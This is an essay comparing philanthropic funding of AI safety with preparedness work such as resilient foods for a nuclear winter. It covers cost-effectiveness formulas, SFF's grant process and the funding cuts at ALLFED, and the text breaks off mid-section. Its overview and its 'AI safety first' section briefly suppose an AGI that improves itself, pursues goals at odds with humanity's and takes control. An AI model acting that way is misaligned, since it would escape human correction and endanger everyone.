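# AI safety research or catastrophe preparedness: how philanthropists choose when the two compete for funds

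## What the two kinds of work are and how donors compare them

A small group of philanthropists pays for most of the work on disasters that could end or permanently damage civilisation. Some of their money goes to AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Some goes to preparedness, which is work done in advance so that survivors can get food and other essential supplies during and after a catastrophe. The donors disagree widely about how much good a dollar does in each area, so they also disagree about how to divide the money.

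Suppose a donor has $1 million and applications from two groups, each of which could use the whole sum. One group studies AI alignment, which means how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. The other plans how to produce food if smoke or ash blocks the sun for several years. The first would produce experiments and papers, and the second would produce a national emergency plan and perhaps a tested design for a food factory, so the donor needs a common unit to compare them.

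### What each applicant would do with the money

Alignment research is the technical part of AI safety. Researchers train and test models, look inside them for signs of unintended goals, and devise ways to supervise systems whose work humans cannot easily check. Others in the field draft safety standards or argue for laws. Most of the money pays for salaries and computing time.

The main worry behind AI safety research is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) summarize the usual argument in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. An AGI could do the work of AI programmers, so it could improve itself, perhaps very quickly. Nothing guarantees that its goals would suit humanity, and it could pursue them with great power. They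 also mention a slower route, in which developers give systems goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones they care about, such as reducing reported crime rather than crime itself, and the errors compound.

The food group worries about catastrophes that block sunlight. According to the same paper, the most likely cause is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun for five to ten years. A supervolcanic eruption or a large asteroid could do something similar but is less likely. The world stores about half a year of food. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war would die if the darkness lasted five years. That estimate assumes that trade continues but that nobody sends aid, migrates or fights over what is left. All four authors have ties to research on emergency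 food, and two have also published on AI safety.

Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would be very expensive and slow, and buying it up quickly would leave millions more people malnourished now. The group therefore works on resilient foods, which people can produce with little or no sunlight: seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from wood and other plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen. Simple greenhouses in the tropics might also work. Pilot plants for new industrial processes commonly cost $1 million to $20 million each, so the donor's grant might not cover even one, but it could pay for cheaper work. Denkenberger and colleagues think the most valuable early step is to make sure national leaders would hear about these foods in a crisis.

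The same preparations would help in smaller shocks that cut world harvests by around a tenth, such as a regional nuclear war, a new crop disease, or extreme weather in several grain-growing regions at once. Food prices would rise beyond what the poorest can pay, even though people could in principle make up the loss by wasting less food and eating grain that would otherwise go to animals and biofuel.

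Preparedness also covers loss of industry, meaning a regional or global failure of electricity and everything that depends on it. The cause could be a solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse, a cyberattack or a pandemic that keeps essential workers at home. Loss of industry needs separate plans because it is nearly the opposite of a nuclear winter. Crops still get sunlight, but fuel, fertiliser and pumps run short, and foods made in factories are of little use. Preparedness does not include efforts to prevent nuclear war, which already attract billions of dollars a year.

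### Disasters that people recover from and disasters that they do not

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or harms a large share of humanity. Existential risk is a narrower category, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines as a threat of premature extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable future development. This includes a collapse of civilisation if nobody ever rebuilds. The US Congress chose a tighter definition. Pielke (2024) reports in *Global Existential Risks* that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 limits the term to outcomes that result in human extinction. The difference matters for the food group because, under the Act's definition, a permanent collapse with survivors would be catastrophic but not existential, and most of the long-term case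 for preparedness would no longer concern existential risk.

Why should a donor care so much whether people recover? Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger gap between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was very much larger, because the survivors of the first could go on to have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Bostrom puts a conservative number on that future. If the planet supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives about a century, then

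10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

On that figure, cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 100 million lives in expectation. The calculation assumes, as Bostrom states, that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. A donor who rejects either assumption, or who gives mainly to protect people now alive, has much less reason to treat the two wars so differently.

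A donor who accepts them will measure harm as a share of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the total value it could still achieve. Extinction would destroy all of it. A war that kills billions but leaves a 95% chance of full recovery would destroy about 5%, in expectation. The food group's application depends almost entirely on the chance of recovery, and Bostrom's view does not help its case. He expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a global nuclear war, and says that anyone who claims otherwise should explain why.

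Denkenberger and colleagues offer several reasons the loss from a war could be permanent. Earlier generations have already used up the fossil fuels and minerals that were easiest to reach. The stable climate of the last 10,000 years might not return. Survivors might lose the trust that large societies need, or the trauma might make a later disaster more likely, such as a lasting global tyranny. Worse values might also take hold after the war, and AGI might then make them permanent. These are plausible reasons that a permanent loss could happen, but they are not estimates of how often it would.

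### Choosing a cause before choosing a project

Donors rarely begin with a full calculation. They usually screen causes by importance (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how little others already spend on it) and tractability (how much progress more money would bring). In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving, a major funder, describes how it uses these criteria. Its staff have looked at hundreds of possible causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. They survey each one quickly, then study the promising ones at length before opening a fund. They note that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research money, which shows how spending can be out of proportion to importance. The funder now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability,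 which it has found hard to judge in advance.

The three parts can form an actual equation. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, they multiply together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share of the problem solved for a given percentage rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources per extra dollar)

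The middle terms cancel, leaving what the donor wants to know. The answers are rough. 80,000 Hours scores each part on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of a hundred. The guide also warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does compared with "global health". "Feeding people after a nuclear war" is a narrow problem and "AI safety" a broad one, so a difference in their scores may reflect how narrowly each is defined.

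A more basic difficulty is that a donor with two applications has to choose between projects. Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation frameworks*, points out that projects are solutions, while the three-part framework assesses causes, which are problems. The donor might score AI safety higher overall, but the alignment group applying to her might be planning experiments that a large AI company will run next year anyway. Or the food group might be working on a neglected problem with a bad plan. Dickens recommends using the framework for a first look at a cause, then directly estimating what extra money would do in each project.

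Not everyone accepts the line between the two. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* (EA is effective altruism, the movement many of these donors come from) argues that it often does not exist, and 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* says readers can use the same three headings to compare projects within one area. A donor can indeed narrow "the problem" to a single grant, and the equation will still hold. But she then has to know what that grant would achieve, so she is making the direct estimate that Dickens asks for, under other names.

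### The formula

For preparedness, the direct estimate multiplies four quantities and divides by the cost:

value per dollar = p × T × L × m ÷ C

Here p is the yearly chance of the disaster, T the number of years the preparation stays useful, L the share of long-term potential the disaster would destroy, m the share of that loss the preparation averts, and C the cost. Multiplying p by T slightly overstates the chance of at least one disaster, but this does not matter while the product is small. Plans go out of date, which limits T. Denkenberger and colleagues note that AGI might also limit T, since it would either destroy humanity or supply technology that makes a failed harvest far easier to survive.

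For AI safety the formula is shorter:

value per dollar = R × a ÷ C

R is the total risk from AI, given the safety work that others will do anyway, and a is the share of that risk that the extra work averts. These models usually have no separate term for the share of potential lost, because their builders take an AI catastrophe to mean extinction or something about as final. They have no yearly rate either, because the risk comes from a transition that happens once, at an unknown date. Denkenberger and colleagues used this pattern in their published comparison of the two fields, with a range of values for each input.

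The following numbers are invented, and chosen only because they are round. Suppose the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 0.5%, preparations last 20 years, a war would destroy 10% of long-term potential, and a programme costing about $100 million would avert a tenth of that loss. Then

0.005 × 20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 0.1% of long-term potential. Funders would call this ten basis points, a basis point being one hundredth of a percentage point, and would say that the programme costs $10 million per basis point. Suppose also that the total risk from AI is 10%, and that another $1 billion of safety work would avert a hundredth of it:

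0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The gain is again ten basis points, at $100 million per basis point. The expected loss of long-term potential over the 20 years is 10% from AI here and 1% from nuclear war, but preparedness still costs a tenth as much per basis point.

### The next dollar

Those prices are averages over a whole programme, but a donor needs to know the marginal value, which is the good the next dollar would do given what people have already spent. Marginal value is lower than average value because sensible funders pay for the best opportunities first.

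A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. If x is the total spent so far, the good done is k × ln(x) plus a constant, and the next dollar is worth k ÷ x. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this pattern should appear in any field made up of many different problems whose costs vary widely. One of his examples is drug development in the United States, where spending has grown exponentially while the number of approvals has risen only linearly, as the rule predicts. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. The rule is approximate, and Cotton-Barratt expects it to fail at the very beginning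 of a field, where returns may be higher than it predicts, and at the very end, where they may be lower.

Suppose that, in the invented example, people have already spent $1 million on preparedness and $1 billion on AI safety. The programme would raise preparedness spending to $100 million, and the extra billion would double AI safety spending. Going from $1 million to $100 million takes between six and seven doublings, so each is worth about 1.5 of the programme's ten basis points. The single doubling of AI safety spending is worth all ten. The donor's $1 million would therefore gain about 1.5 basis points in preparedness, where it doubles total spending, and about 0.014 in AI safety, where it adds 0.1%.

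That hundredfold advantage shrinks as other donors follow her. Money does the most good when an extra dollar would achieve the same in either field, since otherwise moving money between them would do more good. With these numbers, that happens when total spending on preparedness reaches about $150 million, compared with $1 billion for AI safety. Beyond that point, new money should be split in the same proportion, with 87% going to AI safety. So the donor can believe that AI is the larger risk and that AI safety should receive most of the money overall, and still give her own $1 million to the food group.

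Changing a single input can reverse this result. If she agreed with Bostrom that people would very probably rebuild, and put the loss from a nuclear war at 0.05% of long-term potential instead of 10%, the gain from her $1 million in preparedness would fall from 1.5 basis points to about 0.0075, and the same sum would do about twice as much good in AI safety. The result also depends on how she counts past spending. Companies already make protein from natural gas and grow mushrooms for commercial reasons, and if $30 million of that work counts as preparedness, the next dollar there would do about a thirtieth as much good as she first thought.

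## The case for AI safety first, and the funders who act on it

Most of the money that large donors now spend on existential risk goes to AI. People who think it should go there make four claims:

- AI accounts for the largest share of existential risk.
- An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to recover, while a nuclear war would leave survivors.
- There may be only a few years in which safety work can still change the outcome.
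- If advanced AI turns out well, it will reduce most of the other risks.

Each claim changes a number in the formulas for the two fields, and a donor can accept one without the others.

### The argument

Bostrom argued in 2013 that most existential risk comes from human activity, and that the biggest dangers seem to lie in technologies that nobody has developed yet, a category that covers engineered diseases as well as AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. In its 2026 call for applications, the fund warns specifically about AI, which it says could replace humanity altogether if people are careless. It cites a public statement on extinction risk whose signatories include the heads of major AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field. The signatories asked the world to make AI risk a priority alongside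 pandemics and nuclear war, but did not rank it first.

David Denkenberger, the best-known advocate of preparedness, agrees that AI safety should get more money in total than preparedness (Denkenberger 2025, *ALLFED emergency appeal*). He is the lead author of the 2022 paper on resilient foods and a co-founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the main organisation working on such foods. He disagrees with the AI-first donors about where the next dollar should go, which depends on more than the size of the risk.

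The claim about survivors matters more to the comparison. Bostrom expects people to rebuild after a nuclear war (see the previous section). Even if five years of darkness killed 90% of the war's survivors, as estimated, several hundred million people could still be alive. The smoke would clear within about a decade, and they could start again. Survivors of an AI catastrophe might never get that chance, because an AGI that had taken control in pursuit of other goals would still be there. In the slower failure that Denkenberger and colleagues describe, billions might live on, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if they could never correct the course.

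80,000 Hours acted on the claim about time in 2025, when it announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It considered it plausible that AI companies would build AGI by 2030, and thought people had done fairly little so far to reduce the risks. It gives career advice rather than grants, but that advice affects where researchers work. If its forecast is right, money that arrives in 2032 may be too late to affect the outcome. But a short deadline also makes some safety work less useful. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in alignment today may finish after AGI exists, so a donor who expects AGI soon has a strong reason to favor work that produces results quickly.

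Denkenberger and colleagues themselves think a safe AGI would make famine far easier to survive, which supports the last claim. Food plans would then matter only in the years before AGI, whereas success with AI would keep protecting people against famine and much else. SFF's organisers are more cautious about the one other risk they discuss at length, climate change. They think AI may speed up the move to carbon-neutral energy but may also increase energy demand. Denkenberger adds that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and attacks on the electricity grid more likely in the meantime.

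How far do these claims move the numbers? In the invented example of the previous section, a $100 million food programme stayed useful for 20 years, and a nuclear war destroyed 10% of long-term potential. Suppose instead that AGI arrives in five years and that the war would destroy only 2%. Then the programme would gain

0.005 × 5 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.00005

or half a basis point instead of ten. It would cost $200 million per basis point, twice as much as the AI programme. On these averages AI wins. On the next dollar it still loses, because so little money has gone to preparedness. The donor's $1 million would gain about 0.075 basis points with the food group and 0.014 with the alignment group. With AGI five years away, she would have to put the loss from a nuclear war below about 0.4% of long-term potential before alignment became the better grant. Someone as confident of recovery as Bostrom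 could easily do that. Someone who merely thinks that AI is the bigger risk, and that it is coming soon, has not yet shown that it should get the next dollar.

### How SFF turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is unusual in requiring its evaluators to state what the next dollar is worth. It recruits a panel of outside evaluators, called recommenders. There were six in the second half of 2023 and twelve in each of the next two years. Software then turns their estimates into grant amounts. SFF calls this the S-process (the S stands for simulation), and the most detailed description is in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023).

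Each recommender gives every applicant a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommender decides, among other things, how valuable the first dollar is and how many dollars would be useful. The software then goes round the panel, one recommender at a time, and sends some of that person's money to the applicant who would do the most good with the next dollar, according to that person's curves. If another recommender has already funded an applicant's best work, the next person can spend elsewhere.

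Suppose two recommenders, Anna and Ben, each have $100,000 to give and only two applicants, an alignment group and a food group. Anna scores the first dollar to the alignment group at 10 and the first dollar to the food group at 4. Ben scores them at 5 and 9. They agree that the alignment group could use up to $500,000 and the food group up to $200,000, and that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at those amounts.

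Anna gives her whole $100,000 to the alignment group, because even after that she scores another dollar there at 8. Ben gives his $100,000 to the food group. He scores his last dollar there at 4.5, and would score a dollar for the alignment group at only 4 once it has Anna's money. If the two had averaged their scores and spent the $200,000 together, the food group would have received about $42,000, and if Ben had shared Anna's scores, it would have received nothing.

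SFF wants this result. It says its process generally favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited to fund, and that the grants do not represent the panel's average opinion. Since 2024 it has also included an artificial recommender whose curves average everyone else's, which gives some weight to broad but mild support.

Tallinn uses a similar method to decide how much money each recommender directs, drawing a curve for the value of deferring to that person. The recommenders see a first set of results, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting. Tallinn can then make final changes, and can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

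Recommenders can direct very unequal amounts. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divided its panel into a Main Track of six people and two specialised tracks of three people each. It had expected the Freedom Track, which is about avoiding concentrations of power, to direct between $2 million and $4 million. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), that track directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the Main Track. The Fairness Track, which is about using AI to help people with little power, directed $1.8 million. An applicant's result can therefore depend heavily on which recommender likes it and how much Tallinn trusts that person.

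### What SFF funded in 2025, and its plans for 2026

The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million that SFF had forecast. About $9.7 million of this was in the form of matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. SFF does not divide the total by cause, but an outside count of the 89 recommended organisations gives a good idea of the split:

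| Cause | Best guess | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2–30.6 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3–2.9 million | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.16 million | $0.03–0.29 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | $1.3–2.9 million | 6% |

The person who made the count looked briefly at each organisation's website and assigned it to one or two causes. The low estimate for each cause includes only organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The high estimate adds the whole grant of any organisation that does some work on it, and the best guess is the midpoint. The count considers only what each group had done in the past two years, which raises the AI share because many older grantees had recently moved into AI. That is reasonable for judging what the money paid for in 2025. The person counting may have misjudged some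 groups, but expected corrections to change no cause's estimate by more than a few percent. The category that includes food after a nuclear war received less than 1% of the money, even in the high estimate.

The "AI" category here is also broad, so alignment research received considerably less than the 86%. The largest grants went to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development ($2.0 million), the AI Policy Institute ($1.6 million) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation ($1.6 million). A centre for journalism about AI received $783,000.

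SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including $14 million to $28 million in its main round. The rest was for three new themes, with $2 million to $4 million each: climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement, which includes research on raising human intelligence so that people can keep pace with AI. The fund expected to announce the main grants in September 2026 and the themed ones by the end of November.

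SFF says the themes are for work that may not have found support in its earlier rounds, but preparedness is not among them. The climate theme invites projects on agricultural innovation, but its subject is the causes and effects of a warming climate, and a nuclear winter would be a sudden cooling. Tallinn's stated priorities include data centre certification, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and beneficial uses of AI such as health care.

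### What the shift did to ALLFED

Denkenberger founded ALLFED with Ray Taylor in 2017, and SFF supplied most of its money for years. SFF had given it nearly $1.3 million by June 2022, according to the entry on ALLFED at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. *2022 allfed highlights* (2022) acknowledged that ALLFED was also a grantee of the FTX Future Fund. This second large backer closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022, which left ALLFED more dependent on SFF.

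SFF was generous at first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $1,159,000 for ALLFED in a single half-year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists about a tenth of that, and the sum fell again the following year. The round totals below come from the 2024 and 2025 announcements and, for the first half of 2023, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*:

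| Round | Recommended for ALLFED | Round total | ALLFED's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $1,159,000 | $21 million | 5.5% |
| 2024 | $113,000 | $19 million | 0.6% |
| 2025 | $30,000 | $34.3 million | 0.09% |

Under SFF's rules, ALLFED should have received $40,000 in 2025, slightly more than the table shows, because it had a Speculation Grant of that amount. Speculation Grants are small advances that trusted individuals can approve before the panel finishes its work. An applicant keeps the advance if it is larger than the final recommendation.

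ALLFED learned of the reduction at the end of 2024. In the first half of 2025, Denkenberger published an appeal for $800,000 and warned that without new money ALLFED would have to halve its budget and cut jobs in June. He pointed out that ALLFED's annual needs were less than 1% of what the effective altruism movement was spending on AI safety. Readers donated, some as little as $100 and one about $6,000, but these gifts could not replace a funder of that size.

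By November 2025 ALLFED had gone ahead with the cuts, halving its programmes and its team and putting several projects on hold, according to a second appeal, *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*. It needed about $400,000, on top of what it expected from large funders, to keep its core staff and most important projects going for another year. ALLFED published sixteen papers in 2025, but much of that research probably began before the cuts.

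Most of the projects that might not happen were cheap. ALLFED wanted $80,000 to study how people could survive a nuclear war that also destroyed industry and supply chains, and another $80,000 for plans to keep essential services running in an extreme pandemic. An experiment growing crops in a chamber under nuclear-winter conditions would cost $100,000, and another year of student work on adapting cars to generate electricity after the grid fails would cost $30,000. Each amount is well below the average grant in SFF's 2025 round, which was about $385,000 per organisation.

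### Why ALLFED lost the money

Denkenberger attributes the cut to a shift in SFF's strategic priorities towards AI safety. In its announcements, SFF gives amounts and describes the process but does not explain why any particular applicant got what it did, so the published figures can only support or weaken ALLFED's explanation.

A shortage of money does not explain the decline in ALLFED's share, which kept falling even though SFF's 2024 round was nearly as large as the one in the first half of 2023 and its 2025 round was much larger. Two other groups with a broad interest in catastrophes also disappeared from SFF's list in 2025, although they may not have applied. In 2024 SFF had recommended $424,000 for Global Shield, which presses governments to prepare for catastrophic risks of all kinds, and $53,000 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

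ALLFED's small grants are more informative than an ordinary rejection because, under the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender with a large budget would have been enough, as Ben's $100,000 was for the food group. In 2024 the six people on the Main Track gave ALLFED nothing, and its $113,000 came from the Freedom Track and the artificial average recommender. In 2025 it got only $30,000, all from the Freedom Track. ALLFED's other income was not growing to make up for this, so its next dollar should have become more valuable to anyone who thought it was doing good work and believed in diminishing returns. Either the recommenders did not think it had, or they thought the next dollar for AI had become even more valuable.

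None of this shows what the recommenders thought of the arguments about nuclear war. A recommender could believe that preparedness is worth funding and still doubt that ALLFED is the right organisation to do it. The panel also changes from round to round, and SFF tells applicants that a new panel may hold different opinions. Expertise may matter too. Two of the Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and people who work on AI may find it easier to judge an alignment project than a plan for seaweed farms.

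### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is much larger than SFF and could have replaced ALLFED's lost income with a tiny part of its budget. Its 226 published AI safety grants for 2025 totalled about $400 million. That total may include a little other work, because it combines the funder's AI programme with a smaller fund for global catastrophic risks in general. A rough outside estimate for 2026 is $1 billion. Nearly all the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

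ALLFED has never received a grant from the funder known in 2025 as Open Philanthropy. When a donor asked why that year, ALLFED replied that several of the funder's teams had discussed its request and found no fit with their programmes, but that the funder had never given it a direct reason. In its November appeal, ALLFED suggests that the reason is Open Philanthropy's priorities for catastrophic risk, which do not include nuclear war, climate change or general resilience. It adds that the funder seems to spend very little on catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity. That explanation fits what ALLFED told the donor, but it comes from the disappointed applicant.

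Coefficient Giving once gave about $3 million to Pennsylvania State University for research on emergency food supplies, which is very close to ALLFED's work, so it does not seem to object to the subject itself. A more likely obstacle is that it chooses causes before projects. An application that fits no open programme may never reach the stage where someone estimates what the money would do, even if the estimate would have been high. The funder's growing emphasis on a problem's importance would also lead anyone who believes AI is the largest risk to favour AI, though Coefficient Giving has not given this as its reason for turning ALLFED away.

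### Other funders

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, could not have filled the gap. It paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). It has since shrunk, and its AI safety grants in 2025 totaled only about $3 million. ALLFED's $800,000 would have equaled more than a quarter of that.

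Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. It also gave ALLFED a grant for policy work in the United States, which *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (Garcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) calls significant. ALLFED is using the money to argue for a rule that would automatically pause biofuel production in a global food crisis, so that people could eat the crops. A funder can evidently think AI deserves most of the money and still find a preparedness project worth funding. According to ALLFED, Longview and Founders Pledge, an organisation through which entrepreneurs give part of their wealth to charity, are the only funders connected with effective altruism that still seem active on nuclear risk.

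Some of the shortage has causes other than donors choosing AI. In 2021, well before SFF's cut, the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced that it would leave the field. Its grants went mostly to policy and prevention, so its departure took little money directly from resilient foods, but it left fewer foundation staff who know about nuclear risk and might take an interest in what happens after a war. ALLFED also mentions that some donors are now filling gaps in global health left by the closure of USAID, the American government's aid agency.

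### New money from the AI industry

The money available for AI safety is growing quickly, and some of the new donors got their wealth from AI companies. The figures below are approximate, and those for 2026 are forecasts, some made by doubling what a funder gave in the first half of the year.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
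| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

A few smaller funders bring the total to about $550 million in 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because the funders also give to one another. If the forecast is roughly right, spending will triple in a year. Under logarithmic returns, that would cut the value of the next dollar for AI safety by about two-thirds. It would also make SFF, whose decisions have mattered so much to ALLFED, a minor funder in the field.

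The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the clearest case of money from the AI industry. It plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The co-founders of Anthropic, another leading AI company, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is in the company's shares. Donors with this background may well lean towards AI safety because they know the subject and many of the people who work on it, but this is a guess. A few of them could still change ALLFED's position with grants that are tiny relative to their budgets.

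The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. It does not cover feeding people after a collapse of the electricity grid, though better cybersecurity could make such a collapse less likely.

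## The case for resilient foods: a model that compares them with AI safety

ALLFED's argument to donors depends heavily on the 2022 paper about resilient foods. Denkenberger wrote it with Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce, who have both worked with him on emergency food. They modelled how much a dollar spent on resilient foods or AI safety would improve humanity's long-term potential, and resilient foods came out ahead in all their main results.

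### What the authors claim

Denkenberger and colleagues claim that the next dollar does more good in resilient foods than in AI safety. However, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a companion paper by the same four authors, states that AI safety is more important and should receive more money in total.

Denkenberger and colleagues did not want donors to move money out of AI safety. They later explained that they chose it for the comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk. If resilient foods could be as cost-effective as AI safety, that would be a reason to give them new money. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), Denkenberger had also written that he did not advocate cutting AI funding.

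They were bolder on timing, advising donors to spend most of about $100 million on resilient foods within a few years, because a war could start at any time and experts in related fields, such as biofuel, could begin work quickly. By their figures, AI safety was then getting about $10 million a year, so resilient foods would have received more for a while. AI safety funding has since grown more than fiftyfold, so the same advice would no longer put resilient foods ahead.

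The authors argue, in part, that nobody else will pay for the cheap early work. The companies that make protein from natural gas sell it as fish feed and have little reason to plan how their factories could feed people in a disaster. Government disaster agencies do not focus on global catastrophes. The authors expected the large sums already committed to AI safety to cover the best opportunities there anyway.

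### Two versions of the food model

Most of the inputs are very uncertain, so the model uses a range for each one instead of a single value. It draws a random value for every input, estimates what a dollar achieves in each field, and repeats this up to 32,000 times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, is standard in insurance.

They ran two versions with the same structure. The S model combines Denkenberger's inputs with a survey of researchers who study global catastrophic risk. The E model uses Sandberg's estimates. The table gives each input's mean, followed by its range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

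| Input | S model | E model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $80 million (26–190) | $40 million (10–100) |
| Years it stays useful | 20 (5–50) | 75 (30–150) |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% (0.006–2%) | 0.5% (0.02–1.5%) |
| Yearly chance of a 10% harvest shortfall | 3% (1–8%) | 0.9% (0.5–1.5%) |
| Long-term potential lost in a war | 42% (1–90%) | 7% (5–10%) |
| Long-term potential lost in a shortfall | 13% (0.03–40%) | 0.03% (0.001–0.1%) |
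| Share of the war loss averted | 30% (3–90%) | 20% (10–50%) |
| Share of the shortfall loss averted | 30% (2–70%) | 30% (10–70%) |
| Benefit lost to moral hazard, war | 4% (1–10%) | 0.4% (0.1–1%) |
| Benefit lost to moral hazard, shortfall | 2% (0.5–5%) | 0.04% (0.01–0.1%) |

The cost covers planning, research and development before a disaster. The paper compares it with the $7.1 billion that the research centres behind the green revolution received over 30 years to breed better varieties of several staple grains. It argues that resilient foods should need far less, because companies are already developing several of them.

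The S model assumes that food plans stay useful for 20 years, a figure from an earlier study by Denkenberger and Pearce. Sandberg chose about 75 years because industrial equipment and infrastructure take roughly that long to be replaced. Such a long period is hard to reconcile with the authors' view that AGI would make food plans largely irrelevant, unless AGI is many decades away. If the plans were useful for only ten years, the E model's food programme would be worth between a seventh and an eighth as much.

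The two versions give nearly the same yearly chance of war. Both figures leave out wars involving China, and the S model counts only wars that start by mistake, so the authors consider the figures cautious.

The estimates differ most on how much of the future a disaster would destroy. Survey respondents put the loss from a full-scale nuclear war at 42% on average, compared with 30% in an estimate by 80,000 Hours and 7% in Sandberg's inputs. The gap is proportionally much wider for a sudden 10% fall in world harvests, where the survey average is 13% and Sandberg's figure is 0.03%. The authors suggest that a shortfall could do lasting harm by causing instability or even a full-scale nuclear war. Sandberg's numbers fit a different view, in which long-term damage grows much faster than the number of deaths, so smaller disasters do almost no lasting damage.

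The survey asked respondents what share of the loss a planning and research programme costing around $100 million would avert. The S model then pairs their answers with a mean cost of $80 million, which makes the programme look about a quarter more cost-effective than the answers imply. Respondents also thought that ALLFED's work so far, which had cost less than $1 million, would already avert 4% of the loss from a war, while Sandberg put the figure at 0.4%. That work could help if, for instance, someone who knew about resilient foods reached a national leader in time, or officials found one of the dozen or so papers.

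Moral hazard here is the possibility that a backup food plan makes governments less careful about nuclear weapons. The estimate of this effect is based on what happened after scientists first warned of nuclear winter, when the expected death toll from a nuclear war rose from hundreds of millions to billions, or by roughly 1,000%. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, and Mikhail Gorbachev named the nuclear winter studies as one reason. A cut of that size might reduce the damage from a war by only 10%, because the last weapons would hit less populated targets. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives 0.01, so a food plan that removed the fear of famine might increase the damage by about 1%. The S model assumes a larger effect in case this reasoning is wrong, while Sandberg assumed a smaller one because the Soviet Union also cut its arsenal for lack of money. The result barely depends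 on this assumption, since most of the programme's value would remain even if moral hazard cancelled 40% of the benefit.

### The AI safety model

The AI side of the comparison uses a model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which built on work by Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Daniel Dewey. The model was unpublished, but Denkenberger and colleagues considered it the only credible one available to the public. They adjusted it and used it in both versions.

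The first step is to estimate the total risk from AI, which the authors do in two ways. In one, they start with the total existential risk over the next 100 years, which has a mean of 16%, and multiply it by the share that comes from AI, with a mean of 26%. In the other, they estimate the AI risk directly, at 8%. They give the two-step estimate twice the weight of the direct one, because it makes people think harder:

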